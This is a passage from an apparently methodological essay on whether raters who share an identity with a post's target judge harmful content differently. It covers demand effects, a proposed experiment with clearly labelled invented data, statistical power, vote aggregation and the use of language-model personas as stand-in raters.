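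People differ in how they change their choices after a strong hint, as de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth report in the *Online Appendix* to their study. When the researchers asked people to give more in the dictator game, 180 of 266 gave more, 7 gave less and 79 didn't change. In a task about financial risk, 146 of 247 followed the hint, 16 did the opposite and 85 didn't change.

The results by subject weaken the argument further. On religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 without the conversation to 3.33 with it, while the spread of ratings stayed about the same. Shared pressure would produce roughly this pattern. On gender, the spread increased more than on any other subject, but the average hardly moved (from 2.94 to 2.88). Disagreement about the gender posts is therefore little evidence about why ratings of the religion posts rose. Among the 56 people who rated immigration posts,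 more than half of the sample, agreement increased slightly (from 0.082 to 0.096).

Raters may also have thought they were expected to give a personal answer rather than a harsh one. A conversation about raters' backgrounds gives them reason to think the researchers want to hear about those backgrounds, and raters with different backgrounds who oblige will disagree more. Munir and colleagues examined the written explanations of 24 raters. After a conversation, 51% of the explanations relied on the rater's own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of rhetoric, compared with 21% without one. Some of this difference could come from raters writing what they thought was expected. Two of the 12 raters who had the conversation ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence, whatever the post was about.

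The written accounts could also have put pressure on raters. In 5 of the 12 cases the researchers checked, the language model's account contained something the conversation did not support. A rater who reads an account of their own story that overstates their opinions may feel obliged to give ratings that match it.

Some results count against the idea that the conversation simply pushed raters to give higher ratings. A general cue that the researchers wanted to hear about harm should have raised the gender ratings too, although only 24 people rated posts in that part of the study. Several raters also cited their own background as a reason for a *lower* rating. The conversation may have helped some people connect a post with something they knew. A better comparison would have been a conversation of the same length about an unrelated part of life, which would have separated the effect of relevant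 memories from the effect of talking to a chatbot.

### Asking raters to reflect on their identity

*Label from Somewhere* (Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues, 2026) describes how raters experience this kind of request. The study used *reflexive annotating*, a method in which raters explain how their social position affects each judgment. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement. They then highlighted passages, tagged them with parts of their identity such as gender or class, and explained the connection. The researchers later interviewed five of the workers.

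One white woman said that thinking about her racial privilege made her "feel a bit guilty". Another was uncomfortable sharing personal information until she received assurances about how the platform would handle it. A man of mixed heritage found it easier to type his answers alone at a computer. These comments suggest that unmatched raters can feel pressure even when no interviewer is present, and that privacy helps at least some people.

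Some workers gave minimal explanations, and one wrote only the word "Women" for a passage. Arzberger and colleagues interpret such replies as a decision not to put in more effort, and report that other workers' engagement seemed performative. If raters respond to the same request with guilt, withdrawal or performance, their ratings will probably not all move in the same direction.

One Black woman first rated the job advertisement "very fair". While explaining her rating, she noticed that the advertisement required native English speakers and reconsidered, because this could exclude people who speak it fluently as a second language. She may have spotted a real problem that she had missed, or perhaps she concluded from the many questions about identity that she was expected to find one. The advertisements contained deliberate cues about unfairness, and no comparison group rated them without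 reflecting. Even the initial ratings came after a strong cue, because the workers had already listed their ethnicity, gender and ability and described how these had affected their lives.

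## One experiment that separates the explanations

A study that varies only the background notes can't fully separate the effect of the information in them from the effect of what they imply, and it provides little evidence about pressure from other sources. The experiment below varies information and pressure independently, among both matched and unmatched raters. It is an original proposal that nobody has run, and all the ratings in its tables are invented.

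### The design

Researchers use a platform's existing data to recruit migrants and people born in the country, so they don't need a screening question that would reveal the topic. Everyone accepts the same job, described as rating social media posts. A computer then makes two random choices for each person.

- **The reason.** Half of each group reads why the researchers chose them: "because you moved to this country" or "because you were born in this country". The other half reads a sentence of similar length that gives no reason.
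- **The notes.** Everyone sees a two-sentence note above each post. For half of each group, the note explains an expression in the post and gives its common uses, both hostile and harmless. For the other half, it covers something irrelevant, such as how the website counts replies.

With two kinds of rater, two messages and two kinds of note, there are eight groups of people. Each person rates 80 posts from 1 to 5 in random order, 20 from each of these sets:

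| Set | Posts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coded | Hostile to migrants, in words whose hidden meaning researchers can document | Shows the matching gap |
| Look-alikes | The same kinds of words in their ordinary sense | Shows whether raters can tell the two apart |
| Another group | Openly hostile to a group that neither set of raters belongs to | Shows general severity |
| No group | Ordinary and heated posts, such as a rant about a referee | Shows severity when no group is involved |

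No rater sees the same phrase in both its hostile and its harmless sense, because the contrast could reveal the code. The hostile posts about another group should be about as hostile as the coded ones, as rated by separate judges who know the code.

After the last post, raters say why they think the researchers chose them and what they think the researchers hoped to find. They also take a short quiz on the phrases.

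Munir and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment, but its chatbot conversation could both bring back memories and suggest the expected answer. The design here separates information from cues about the expected answer, and adds harmless posts.

### What each explanation would produce

Each cell in the table below gives the matched raters' average, then the unmatched raters' average. In each case, only one explanation is true. In the scale-use and expected-answer cases, all raters already understand the coded phrases.

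| Only cause of the gap | Condition | Coded | Look-alikes | Another group | No group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Irrelevant notes | 3.8 / 3.0 | 2.0 / 2.4 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Knowledge | Explanatory notes | 3.8 / 3.8 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Scale use | All conditions | 4.2 / 3.8 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 3.6 / 3.2 | 2.2 / 1.8 |
| The expected answer | No reason given | 3.8 / 3.8 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
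| The expected answer | Reason given | 4.2 / 3.8 | 2.3 / 2.0 | 3.2 / 3.2 | 1.8 / 1.8 |

If knowledge is the only cause, migrants score the coded posts higher than raters born in the country do, and the look-alikes lower. Migrants' averages for the two sets are 1.8 points apart, compared with 0.6 for raters born in the country. The explanatory notes remove this difference between the groups by raising the scores that raters born in the country give the coded posts and lowering the scores they give the look-alikes. Giving the reason does not change the scores.

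If the groups differ only in severity, migrants will score every set 0.4 points higher, and neither the notes nor the reason will affect the gap. If migrants instead favour the ends of the scale, they will score the mildest posts lower than other raters.

If pressure is the only cause, the gap appears once migrants learn why the researchers chose them. They then raise their scores for the look-alikes almost as much as for the coded posts, so they barely get better at telling the two apart. If people born in the country raised their scores instead, telling raters why they were chosen would shrink or reverse the gap. Researchers should therefore look at how each group's ratings change as well as at the gap.

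A real gap is more likely to have several causes. Here is an invented mixture:

| Notes | Reason | Coded | Look-alikes | Another group | No group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | Not given | 3.8 / 3.0 | 2.2 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Irrelevant | Given | 4.0 / 3.0 | 2.4 / 2.2 | 3.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Explanatory | Not given | 3.8 / 3.4 | 2.2 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 |
| Explanatory | Given | 4.0 / 3.4 | 2.4 / 2.0 | 3.4 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 1.8 |

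A developer who told raters the reason and explained nothing would find a gap of 1.0 on the coded posts. The other results divide it up:

- Withholding the reason removes 0.2, which points to pressure.
- The explanatory notes remove 0.4, which points to knowledge. They also *lower* unmatched raters' scores for the look-alikes, so these raters didn't simply take the notes as a hint to report more harm.
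- Migrants score posts about another group, or no group, 0.2 higher, which points to severity.
- The last 0.2 could come from values, a greater personal stake, or differences in who took part. It could also come from pressure on migrants who guessed the reason. The experiment can't separate these.

A gap of zero can hide two effects that cancel out, as it does for the look-alikes in the first row. Migrants know that these posts are harmless, which lowers their scores by 0.2, but their general severity raises the scores by the same amount.

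### The regression

A regression estimates all these differences together, along with their uncertainty. For each set of posts, the model is:

rating = *a* + *b*₁*M* + *b*₂*N* + *b*₃*R* + *b*₄*MN* + *b*₅*MR* + *b*₆*NR* + *b*₇*MNR* + *u* + *v* + *e*

*M* is +½ for a matched rater and −½ for an unmatched one. *N* is +½ for explanatory notes and −½ for irrelevant ones, and *R* is +½ with the reason and −½ without it. *b*₁ is then the matching gap averaged over the four conditions, *b*₄ is how much explanatory notes change the gap, and *b*₅ is how much the reason changes it. If the variables were coded 0 and 1 instead, *b*₁ would be the gap only among raters who got irrelevant notes and no reason.

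The remaining terms are *u* for the rater's tendency to score high or low, *v* for the post's tendency to receive high or low scores, and *e* for everything else. The researchers fit all four sets in one model so they can compare coefficients between sets. They also let each rater's severity vary by set and the size of the gap vary by post.

| Comparison | What it tests | Value in the mixture |
|---|---|---|
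| *b*₁ for posts about another group | Do matched raters score higher in general? | 0.2 |
| *b*₁ for coded posts minus *b*₁ for another group | Is some of the gap specific to posts about migrants? | 0.5 |
| *b*₄ for coded posts minus *b*₄ for look-alikes | Do the notes help unmatched raters catch up in telling hostile posts from harmless ones? | −0.6 |
| *b*₅ for coded posts | Does giving the reason change the gap? | 0.2 |
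| *b*₇ for coded posts | Does the effect of the reason on the gap depend on the notes? | 0 |

The −0.6 is the change in the gap on coded posts (−0.4) minus the change in the gap on look-alikes (+0.2). If the notes had only given raters a hint that posts were harmful, unmatched raters would have scored both sets higher by similar amounts, and this figure would be close to zero.

Pressure can also affect both groups equally. If the reason raised everyone's scores by 0.3, *b*₅ would be zero and *b*₃ would be 0.3. The coefficient *b*₆ shows whether the notes change the reason's average effect across both groups. With so many coefficients and four sets of posts, some results will look interesting by chance, so the researchers should decide which comparisons matter before they collect ratings.

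The term for each rater is necessary because one person's ratings are not independent of each other. Munir and colleagues found a p-value of 0.029 for the conversation's effect on harm ratings when they compared one average per rater, but 0.00004 when they treated all 1,040 ratings as independent. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found a similar problem in simulations based on toxicity ratings. Detecting a difference in accuracy between two models seemed to take 500 ratings, but it took 2,500 once the simulation accounted for the same people rating whole batches of comments.

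The term for each post serves a similar purpose. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, warn that averaging over items produces too many false positives when researchers want to generalize to other items. A gap on 20 posts might depend on two unusual ones. Some annotation researchers already include both terms. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), for example, fits a model with separate effects for annotators and dialogues.

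### How many raters the experiment needs

For planning, it is easier to count a score of 4 or 5 as a report of harm and compare percentages. Weidinger and colleagues provide a starting point with their combined rates of 45% for matched raters and 39% for unmatched ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 0.05 threshold, each group must supply this many independent ratings:

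(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.39 × 0.61) / (0.45 − 0.39)² ≈ 1,060

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Each rater scores 20 coded posts, so the researchers must also allow for the similarity between one person's ratings. They multiply by the *design effect*, which *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) uses for test items that cluster around the same medical question:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* = 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9

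Here *m* is the number of ratings per person and *ρ* is the correlation between ratings by the same person. Each group therefore needs about 3,070 ratings, or 154 raters.

The 39% is probably a mistake for 41%, in which case the difference would be 4 points and detecting it would take about 350 raters per group. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, but Cucco and colleagues' ten raters each flagged between 13% and 53% of the same comments on immigration, which suggests a correlation of roughly that size. If the correlation were 0.2, each group would need about 255 raters.

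Those numbers are only enough to detect the gap. Testing whether the notes *change* the gap takes more people, as *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains. Suppose there are *n* raters in total and their individual averages have variance *σ*².

1. The gap compares two averages, each from half the raters, so its variance is 2 × *σ*²/(*n*/2) = 4*σ*²/*n*.
2. The change in the gap compares four averages, each from a quarter of the raters, so its variance is 4 × *σ*²/(*n*/4) = 16*σ*²/*n*.

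The variance is four times as large, so detecting a 6-point change takes four times as many raters as detecting a 6-point gap, or 1,232 instead of 308. That puts 154 raters in each of the eight groups. The same raters can be used to test whether the reason changes the gap.

But a change of 6 points means the notes remove the whole gap, and smaller changes are harder to detect. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* explains that the number of people required depends on whether an effect shrinks, disappears or reverses.

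| What the notes do to a 6-point gap | Raters needed in total |
|---|---|
| Reverse it to −6 points | 308 |
| Remove it | 1,232 |
| Remove 70% of it | About 2,500 |
| Remove half of it | About 4,900 |

A study with 308 raters would have an 80% chance of detecting the 6-point gap but only a 10% chance of detecting that the notes removed half of it. If the estimated reduction were statistically significant, it would average about 10 points, which is more than three times the true reduction of 3 points and larger than the gap itself.

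Researchers sometimes try to avoid this problem by testing each group separately. The statistics blog Data Colada warns against concluding that an effect differs between two groups because it is significant in only one. Comparing the sizes of two significant effects by eye is also risky. Munir and colleagues reported that their conversation had a larger effect on people without relevant experience (0.40 points) than on people with it (0.28 points). If raters' averages had a standard deviation of about 0.75, the margin of error on that 0.12-point difference would be nearly 0.6, so the study provides almost no evidence about which group the conversation affected more.

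Choosing better posts would cost less than recruiting thousands more raters. Suppose the researchers choose phrases so obscure to outsiders that matched raters report harm in 80% of the coded posts and unmatched raters in 60%. If the notes raise the unmatched raters' figure to 70%, about 350 raters in total are enough to detect the change. A pilot can identify such posts, but the main experiment needs new raters because some of the large gaps in the pilot will have occurred by chance and will shrink in the next sample.

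The number of posts matters too. Judd and colleagues show that with too few items, adding participants can raise the chance of detecting an effect only up to a limit. Suppose the gap averages 6 points but varies from post to post with a standard deviation of 10. With 20 coded posts, the choice of posts alone gives the average gap a standard error of 2.2 points. Even with unlimited raters, the experiment would have only about a three-quarters chance of detecting the gap.

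The researchers should therefore prepare 80 posts for each set and divide them into four blocks of 20, with each rater scoring one block from each set. This raises the limit to nearly 100%, although because posts vary, detecting the gap would still take almost 40% more raters. With 1,232 raters, each post would get 308 ratings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggests that as many as 100 raters per item can be worthwhile for some measures, so any leftover money would probably be better spent on more posts than on more ratings of each.

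Rating 80 posts at 20 seconds each takes about 27 minutes. Paying 1,232 raters for half-hour sessions at the rate Munir and colleagues paid, 15 to 20 Canadian dollars an hour, would cost roughly 9,000 to 12,000 Canadian dollars before platform fees.

### What the experiment can show about identity

Raters receive the explanatory notes at random, so if those who get them rate differently from those who don't, the notes caused the difference. Even a perfectly measured gap between migrants and other raters doesn't show that being a migrant caused it, because migrant status isn't randomly assigned.

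The same caution applies to how the two groups respond to the notes. *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects* (Bansak, 2017) distinguishes finding that a treatment works better in one group from showing that group membership is the reason. In its example, a training programme for civil servants works better in towns with more civil servants per person. Knowing this may be enough to decide where to run the programme, but hiring more civil servants would not necessarily make it work better, since the towns may differ in other ways. Similarly, the notes might help raters born in the country more because those raters happen to be older and know less internet slang.

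Bansak's solution is to adjust for such differences. Researchers take the raters who got the explanatory notes and estimate the gap between migrants and other people of similar age, education and so on. They do the same for raters who got the irrelevant notes, then subtract one gap from the other. This works only if they have measured every trait that matters and the notes could not have affected those traits, so they should use trait data collected before the experiment.

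Deciding what to adjust for is harder. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) list three obstacles to studying the effects of race: researchers can't change it, almost everything else about a person comes after it, and its categories are unstable. The second obstacle is also a problem for studying migrants, who may have received online abuse because they moved. If researchers compare only people who have received equal amounts of abuse, they remove one way migration could affect ratings. It is better to report the gap both with and without such adjustments.

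Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose treating race as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can change, such as the name on a job application. The proposed experiment applies this approach to migration. Researchers can't make someone a migrant, but they can supply some of the knowledge that migrants may have, and they can tell people that they were chosen for their background. The experiment's conclusions are about those two changes. This may be enough for a developer, who can also change notes and instructions.

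### How the experiment can fail

Many posts in the task concern migrants, so some raters will guess why the researchers chose them and may feel the same pressure as raters who were told. Suppose that knowing the reason raises migrants' scores by 0.5, but 60% of those who weren't told have already guessed it. The experiment would then find an effect of only 0.2. Researchers can detect this problem by checking for a high share of correct guesses in the final questions. Simply excluding the people who guessed may remove those who know most about hostility to migrants, so researchers can instead add more posts on unrelated subjects and run the experiment again.

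Everyone accepts the job before being randomly assigned to one of the eight groups, which prevents a recruitment effect like the one Kim and colleagues found. People may still leave after they read the reason, however. If the number who leave differs between groups, researchers can recalculate the results assuming the missing people would have given especially low or especially high scores.

The notes may still hint at the answer. If scores for the look-alikes rise along with those for the coded posts, or if migrants who already knew the phrases also raise their scores, the researchers should rewrite the notes.

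People can also share an identity without sharing the relevant experience. A migrant who moved from London to Toronto for a job at a bank may never have encountered the coded phrases. People in the unmatched group may have more relevant experience than the platform's records suggest. Munir and colleagues recruited 12 people for having no experience of belonging to a minority religion, but 5 later reported direct personal experience of the topic. If 5 in 12 unmatched raters knew as much as the matched ones, a true gap of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.47.

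The quiz at the end helps to detect this. If many migrants don't know the phrases, or the notes change migrants' ratings as much as other people's, being a migrant is a poor predictor of knowing this subject. Quiz scores can't replace randomly assigning the notes, because people who know more phrases differ from others in many ways. Raters who got the explanatory notes will also have learned some of the answers during the task, so only the other raters' scores measure what people knew beforehand.

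Finally, the causes may interact, so their effects may not simply add up as they do in the invented mixture. A migrant who already gives most coded posts a 5 can't raise those scores under pressure, so knowing the reason will seem to have no effect. An ordinal model, which treats the ratings as ordered steps instead of exact quantities, handles this better than the regression above, but it can't recover a difference that the scale is too short to record. Raters who feel pressure may also treat the notes as instructions. In that case *b*₇ would differ from zero, and the effect of the notes would depend on whether raters knew the reason. Detecting this interaction takes even more raters unless it is large.

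### What a small budget can buy

A researcher who can't afford 1,232 raters can begin with unmatched raters only. They all score the coded posts and the look-alikes, and a random half of them also get explanatory notes. If the notes raise reports of harm on the coded posts from 60% to 70%, about 52 people in each half are enough to detect the change. Paying these 104 people for 15 minutes each would cost around 500 Canadian dollars before fees. This experiment can show that missing information affects unmatched raters' judgments, but not how much of the matching gap it accounts for.

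Giving every rater explanatory notes on a random half of their posts would require even fewer raters. Each person would rate posts both with and without notes, so differences in how severely people rate would largely cancel out. About 32 people would be enough if the notes helped everyone by a similar amount. However, raters who learn one hidden meaning may start looking for others in posts without notes, which would make the notes' effect look smaller than it is.

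A separate small experiment can test the pressure to give an expected answer. Only migrants take part, and a random half of them read the reason. This experiment needs about as many people as the notes do, roughly 100 to detect a change of 10 percentage points and 300 to detect a change of 6.

Existing data can help with planning at almost no cost. Pandita and colleagues used three public datasets that record which ratings came from the same person:

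- DICES has safety ratings of 350 conversations by 123 people, all of whom rated every conversation.
- The Stanford toxicity dataset has ratings of 107,620 comments by 17,280 people, in batches of 20 comments.
- D3code has ratings of 4,554 items by 4,309 people in 21 countries.

A researcher can use these to estimate the correlation among one person's ratings, replacing the assumed value of 0.1, and to see how much severity varies. A researcher can't use them to test the effects of notes or of giving the reason, because nobody randomly varied either.

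*ModelCitizens* comes closer to an experiment. Suvarna and colleagues showed raters each post first alone and then within a discussion. If individual raters can be identified in the data, a researcher could check whether the same unmatched raters moved towards the matched raters' scores after reading the discussion. But everyone saw the two versions in the same order, so some of any change could come from rating similar material a second time.

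## Choosing raters once the cause is known

Each cause of a matching gap calls for a different remedy, and most of the remedies don't begin with changing the raters.

| If the gap comes from | What to change first | When to use matched raters |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Give all raters notes on coded phrases | For codes nobody has documented, or if they still have a higher d′ after everyone reads the notes |
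| Scale use | Adjust scores for each rater's severity | No special reason to |
| The expected answer | Reword the instructions and make the ratings more private | Decide after repeating the comparison |
| Composition | Recruit both groups with the same notice, and weight for traits such as age | Decide after repeating the comparison |
| Values or stakes | Nothing, because neither group is making a mistake | If the developer decides that affected people's judgment should count for more |

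In the invented mixture from the proposed experiment, new instructions, explanatory notes and a severity adjustment would together remove 0.8 points of the 1.0-point gap on coded posts. The remaining 0.2 points would still depend on which group did the rating.

Notes usually cost less than recruiting a matched panel, but they cover only phrases already documented, and hostile groups invent new ones. A few well-informed people can search recent posts for unfamiliar codes and write the notes. Any careful rater can then do most of the rating. The developer should choose those few people with a quiz, whatever group they belong to.

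If raters are giving the answer they think is expected, replacing them won't help, because the new raters will read the same instructions. The developer should first remove from the instructions any statement, like the one in *STAR*, that members of a group are the best judges of harm to it.

A remedy that works for one dataset may not work for another. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language and found that raters' attitudes mattered a good deal, but that how they mattered varied considerably between datasets. Developers should therefore repeat at least a small test when the content or the target group changes.

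### Whose judgment should count

If migrants give the hometown post a 4 and other people give it a 3 only because their values or stakes differ, no accuracy test can settle which score to use, so the developer has to decide whose judgment counts.

One view is that people who suffer a harm have a special claim to judge how serious it is. Weidinger and colleagues argue that affected communities should have priority in judging offence against them, and warn that majority views may otherwise obscure theirs. If migrants make up 15% of the raters and all agree, they will still lose any majority vote in which at least 60% of the other raters disagree with them. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) adds that the targeted communities may draw the line between offence and hatred differently from most raters.

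This argument also applies when matched raters are more lenient. In the data Suvarna and colleagues collected, matched raters saw less harm than unmatched ones in posts about women. It may be sensible for a developer to follow matched raters only when they report more harm, but the reason for doing so would be caution rather than this argument.

The opposing view is that all raters should apply one standard. People can follow a published rule, but they can't predict how a panel matched to a post's target will judge it. If each group sets its own threshold, the same insult may break the rule when aimed at one group but not another. It is also unclear who should judge a post in which one minority attacks another. And raters may protect their own side, as supporters and opponents of vaccination did when they flagged abuse.

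A single standard is also more practical in some settings. Weidinger and colleagues value disagreement between raters but say that red teaming has to produce clear safety recommendations. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, a single label suits tasks in which raters apply a rule, but not tasks that ask for their own views.

Defenders of matching can correctly reply that a common standard isn't neutral, because somebody's values determine what it prohibits. But this is mainly a reason to involve affected people in writing the rule. Migrants could help decide whether a policy forbids hints that they don't belong, and trained raters of any background could then apply it. This keeps the rule predictable without leaving its content to the majority.

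Some tasks require raters from the affected group. For example, a developer that wants to know how migrants react to a post needs ratings from migrants.

### Disagreement within a group

A developer who gives priority to affected people still has to decide what to do when those people disagree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, the researchers recruited people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities through professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Six to nine people rated each set of 100 posts containing a slur that some members of their community have reclaimed. They said whether the slur was used in a derogatory way, and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech if its author was a member of the community and if the author was an outsider.

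The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level.

| Question | F-word | B-word | N-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Report it if the author is a member? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Report it if the author is an outsider? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One post mentioned wanting "a lemonade moment", which one rater took as a reference to the singer Beyoncé and another found meaningless. Some came from people's positions within the community. A trans interviewee saw the f-word as belonging to gay men who aren't trans, and so considered themselves an outsider to it. A developer recruiting "LGBTQ raters" would have counted this person as matched.

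The researchers conclude that in-group annotation alone is "insufficient" to produce reliable labels for reclaimed language. No outsiders rated the posts, so the study doesn't show whether group members disagree more than other people do. The raters also had no training, and people who rate hate speech without detailed guidelines often agree little. Still, the low agreement is a problem for anyone who treats one member's answer as the group's.

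Suppose 60% of migrants would call a post harmful. A single migrant chosen at random will give the minority's answer 40% of the time. A majority vote among three randomly chosen migrants will give that answer 35% of the time, and a vote among 21 will give it 17% of the time. Even if every migrant voted, the majority verdict would not reflect the 40% who disagree, so the developer should report the split along with the verdict.

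### One set of ratings, several verdicts

How a developer combines ratings can determine whether a model's reply passes a safety test. Suppose nine people rate a reply about migrants, and a score above 3 counts as harmful.

| Raters | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Three migrants | 5, 5, 4 | 4.7 |
| Six people born in the country | 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 2.5 |
| All nine | | 3.2 |

- **Averaging** all the ratings gives 3.2, so the reply is unsafe.
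- **Majority vote** makes it safe, because only three of the nine people scored it above 3.
- **Separate reporting** makes it unsafe according to migrants and safe according to everyone else.

The average also depends on how many raters come from each group. If the pool had one migrant and eight people born in the country, and each group's average stayed the same, the overall average would be 2.7 and the reply would pass.

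Reporting each group's ratings separately preserves the most information, but the developer still needs a rule for acting on it. Blocking a reply whenever any group objects protects small groups but causes more false alarms. If ten groups each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless reply, at least one will object about 40% of the time.

In *DisaBench*, for example, two raters judged each of 525 model replies as harmful or safe, and disagreed on 143. A fifth rater then settled the disputes, calling 57 replies harmful and 86 safe. The harm rate was 17.5% among the replies on which the first two raters agreed, and 23.6% across all replies after the disputes were settled. These counts also imply a rate of about 13% if a reply counts as harmful only when both of the first two raters say so, and 40% if one is enough.

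Developers rarely publish enough information for others to try a different rule for combining ratings. Among the datasets covered by *Web(er) of Hate*, 48 use a simple majority and nine discard posts on which raters disagree, where matching is most likely to matter. More than half include no rater demographics, so nobody can recalculate their results by group.

A clearer policy could settle some disagreements without a voting rule. Raters in *STAR* disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes broke the policy, and whether the model was to blame if an attacker had tricked it. Weidinger and colleagues trace such cases to different readings of the instructions. When a third rater was needed, the researchers kept all three ratings, which lets others combine them differently.

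### What matching costs the raters

Small groups are hard to recruit. Weidinger and colleagues fell short of their targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* sought 15 raters for each slur. It received 54 sign-ups, but only 21 people finished the task, and each of them received a $45 gift card.

When few matched raters are available, each has to rate more posts. If 2,000 hostile posts about a group need ten matched ratings each, and 20 members of the group are available, each member has to read 1,000 attacks on people like themselves. Hundreds of unmatched raters could share the same work. A shortage of matched raters also makes the results less reliable, because the habits and opinions of those 20 people are treated as the group's view.

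Matching also requires raters to disclose their identity. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has only 37 Hindu raters among more than 8,000, so a record that also listed a rater's age, income, education and sexuality could identify one of them. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing only broad categories, although that makes it harder for other researchers to check the results.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* lists minimum conditions for recruiting from targeted communities, including fair pay, clear content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support. Weidinger and colleagues gave raters rest and ways to opt out, and paid them for their time so that they had no reason to rush. A developer can also limit exposure by asking matched raters only about ambiguous posts, since recognizing open slurs doesn't require special knowledge. Mixing in harmless posts gives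 raters some relief and lets the developer measure false alarms.

### Language models in place of matched raters

A language model can rate thousands of posts cheaply and isn't harmed by reading abuse. Developers can tell it to answer as a member of a certain group, a method called persona prompting.

Giorgi and colleagues gave a small open-source model the recorded traits of each human rater in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and had it label the same posts. Its personas differed significantly in only 65 of the 1,950 combinations of rater and target, compared with 900 for the human raters, so the assigned identity rarely changed the model's labels much. In the 36 combinations where both humans and personas differed significantly, the direction and strength of their differences were unrelated (a correlation of −0.105).

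Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, reported more encouraging results with Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked it to find hate speech in 1,200 machine-written statements about six groups. With a simple prompt, a persona from the target group did better than an outsider persona for all six groups, but the model did better still with no persona. For statements about women, its F1 score, which balances missed hate against false alarms, was 0.68 with a female persona, 0.62 with a male persona and 0.76 with no persona. When the personas were more detailed, the matched one did better for four groups and worse for two. The answer key came from ordinary crowd workers, so the study couldn't show whether any persona resembled real members of the group.

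In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) made that comparison for 23 open-weight models, using the Reddit comments that Pei and Jurgens had collected. Black raters scored the comments about 0.2 points above the overall average on the five-point scale. Instruction-tuned models raised their scores by about 0.3 points when told to answer as a Black person. Women's scores were almost the same as the average, yet a female persona raised these models' scores by about 0.16 points. Overall, the models' answers were further from Black raters' answers with the Black persona than with no persona.

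The researchers interpret this as a stereotype about who takes offence. A developer that used personas to estimate a matching gap would therefore measure the model's assumptions about the gap. Leaving out the persona isn't neutral either, since these models' default answers were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters.

The problem persists in newer models. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Personas gave the most erratic results of the prompts tested, and often the worst. When GPT-5.2 estimated the average offensiveness ratings of three age groups, its mean error was 19.7 percentage points with personas and 20.1 without. Neither this study nor the one by Occhipinti and colleagues tested content chosen to be about the rater's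 own group, where a persona might do better or worse.

Models do better when asked about a group's average opinion. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the estimates with the answers of at least 50 members of each group. A single model estimate was more accurate than a single person's guess, even when that person belonged to the group. For women, it was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's direct answers.

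That is useful when the alternative is two or three raters, but it isn't a high standard. If a group is split 60 to 40, the share in a sample of four members is typically off by about 24 percentage points. The models also did worse with more specific groups and generally with less common ones. Humans were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently, which is more relevant to a study of matching. Amin and colleagues add that in some high-stakes decisions, affected people's participation may matter more than a better estimate of their opinions.

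Models can also show something like social desirability bias. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) tested three small open models on Twitter posts. One missed 73% of the offensive posts, and another labeled 60% of the harmless posts hate speech. In a human rater, the first error might reflect reluctance to use the label and the second a fear of seeming permissive. Applying those motives to models is only an interpretation, and the three models differ in too many ways to identify a cause. No change to the instructions fixed the errors in all three.

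One of Kotte's results shows why comparing totals is not enough to check a rater, human or machine. The first model put the share of hate speech at exactly the correct figure, 43%, but only because two errors cancelled out. It missed 32% of the hateful posts and wrongly flagged 24% of the others.

Mehrotra and colleagues recommend using human ratings to correct a model's estimates. Suppose a model gives 10,000 posts an average harm rating of 2.6. Migrants rate a random 200 of those posts, and their scores average 0.4 points higher than the model's on the same posts, so the corrected estimate of migrants' average rating is 3.0. In the researchers' test on offensiveness, a correction based on 200 human ratings reduced the mean error for the three age groups to about 4 percentage points.

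They also tried collecting more of the 200 ratings from groups for which the model performed badly. This slightly reduced the error for people over 50, from 5.6 to 5.2 points, but raised the average error across the age groups from 3.9 to 6.0. This approach also gives more of the work to groups that are often already marginalised, and the researchers say pay should reflect this. Either way, the correction improves only a group's average, not the label on any single post, and the human ratings still have to come from members of the group.
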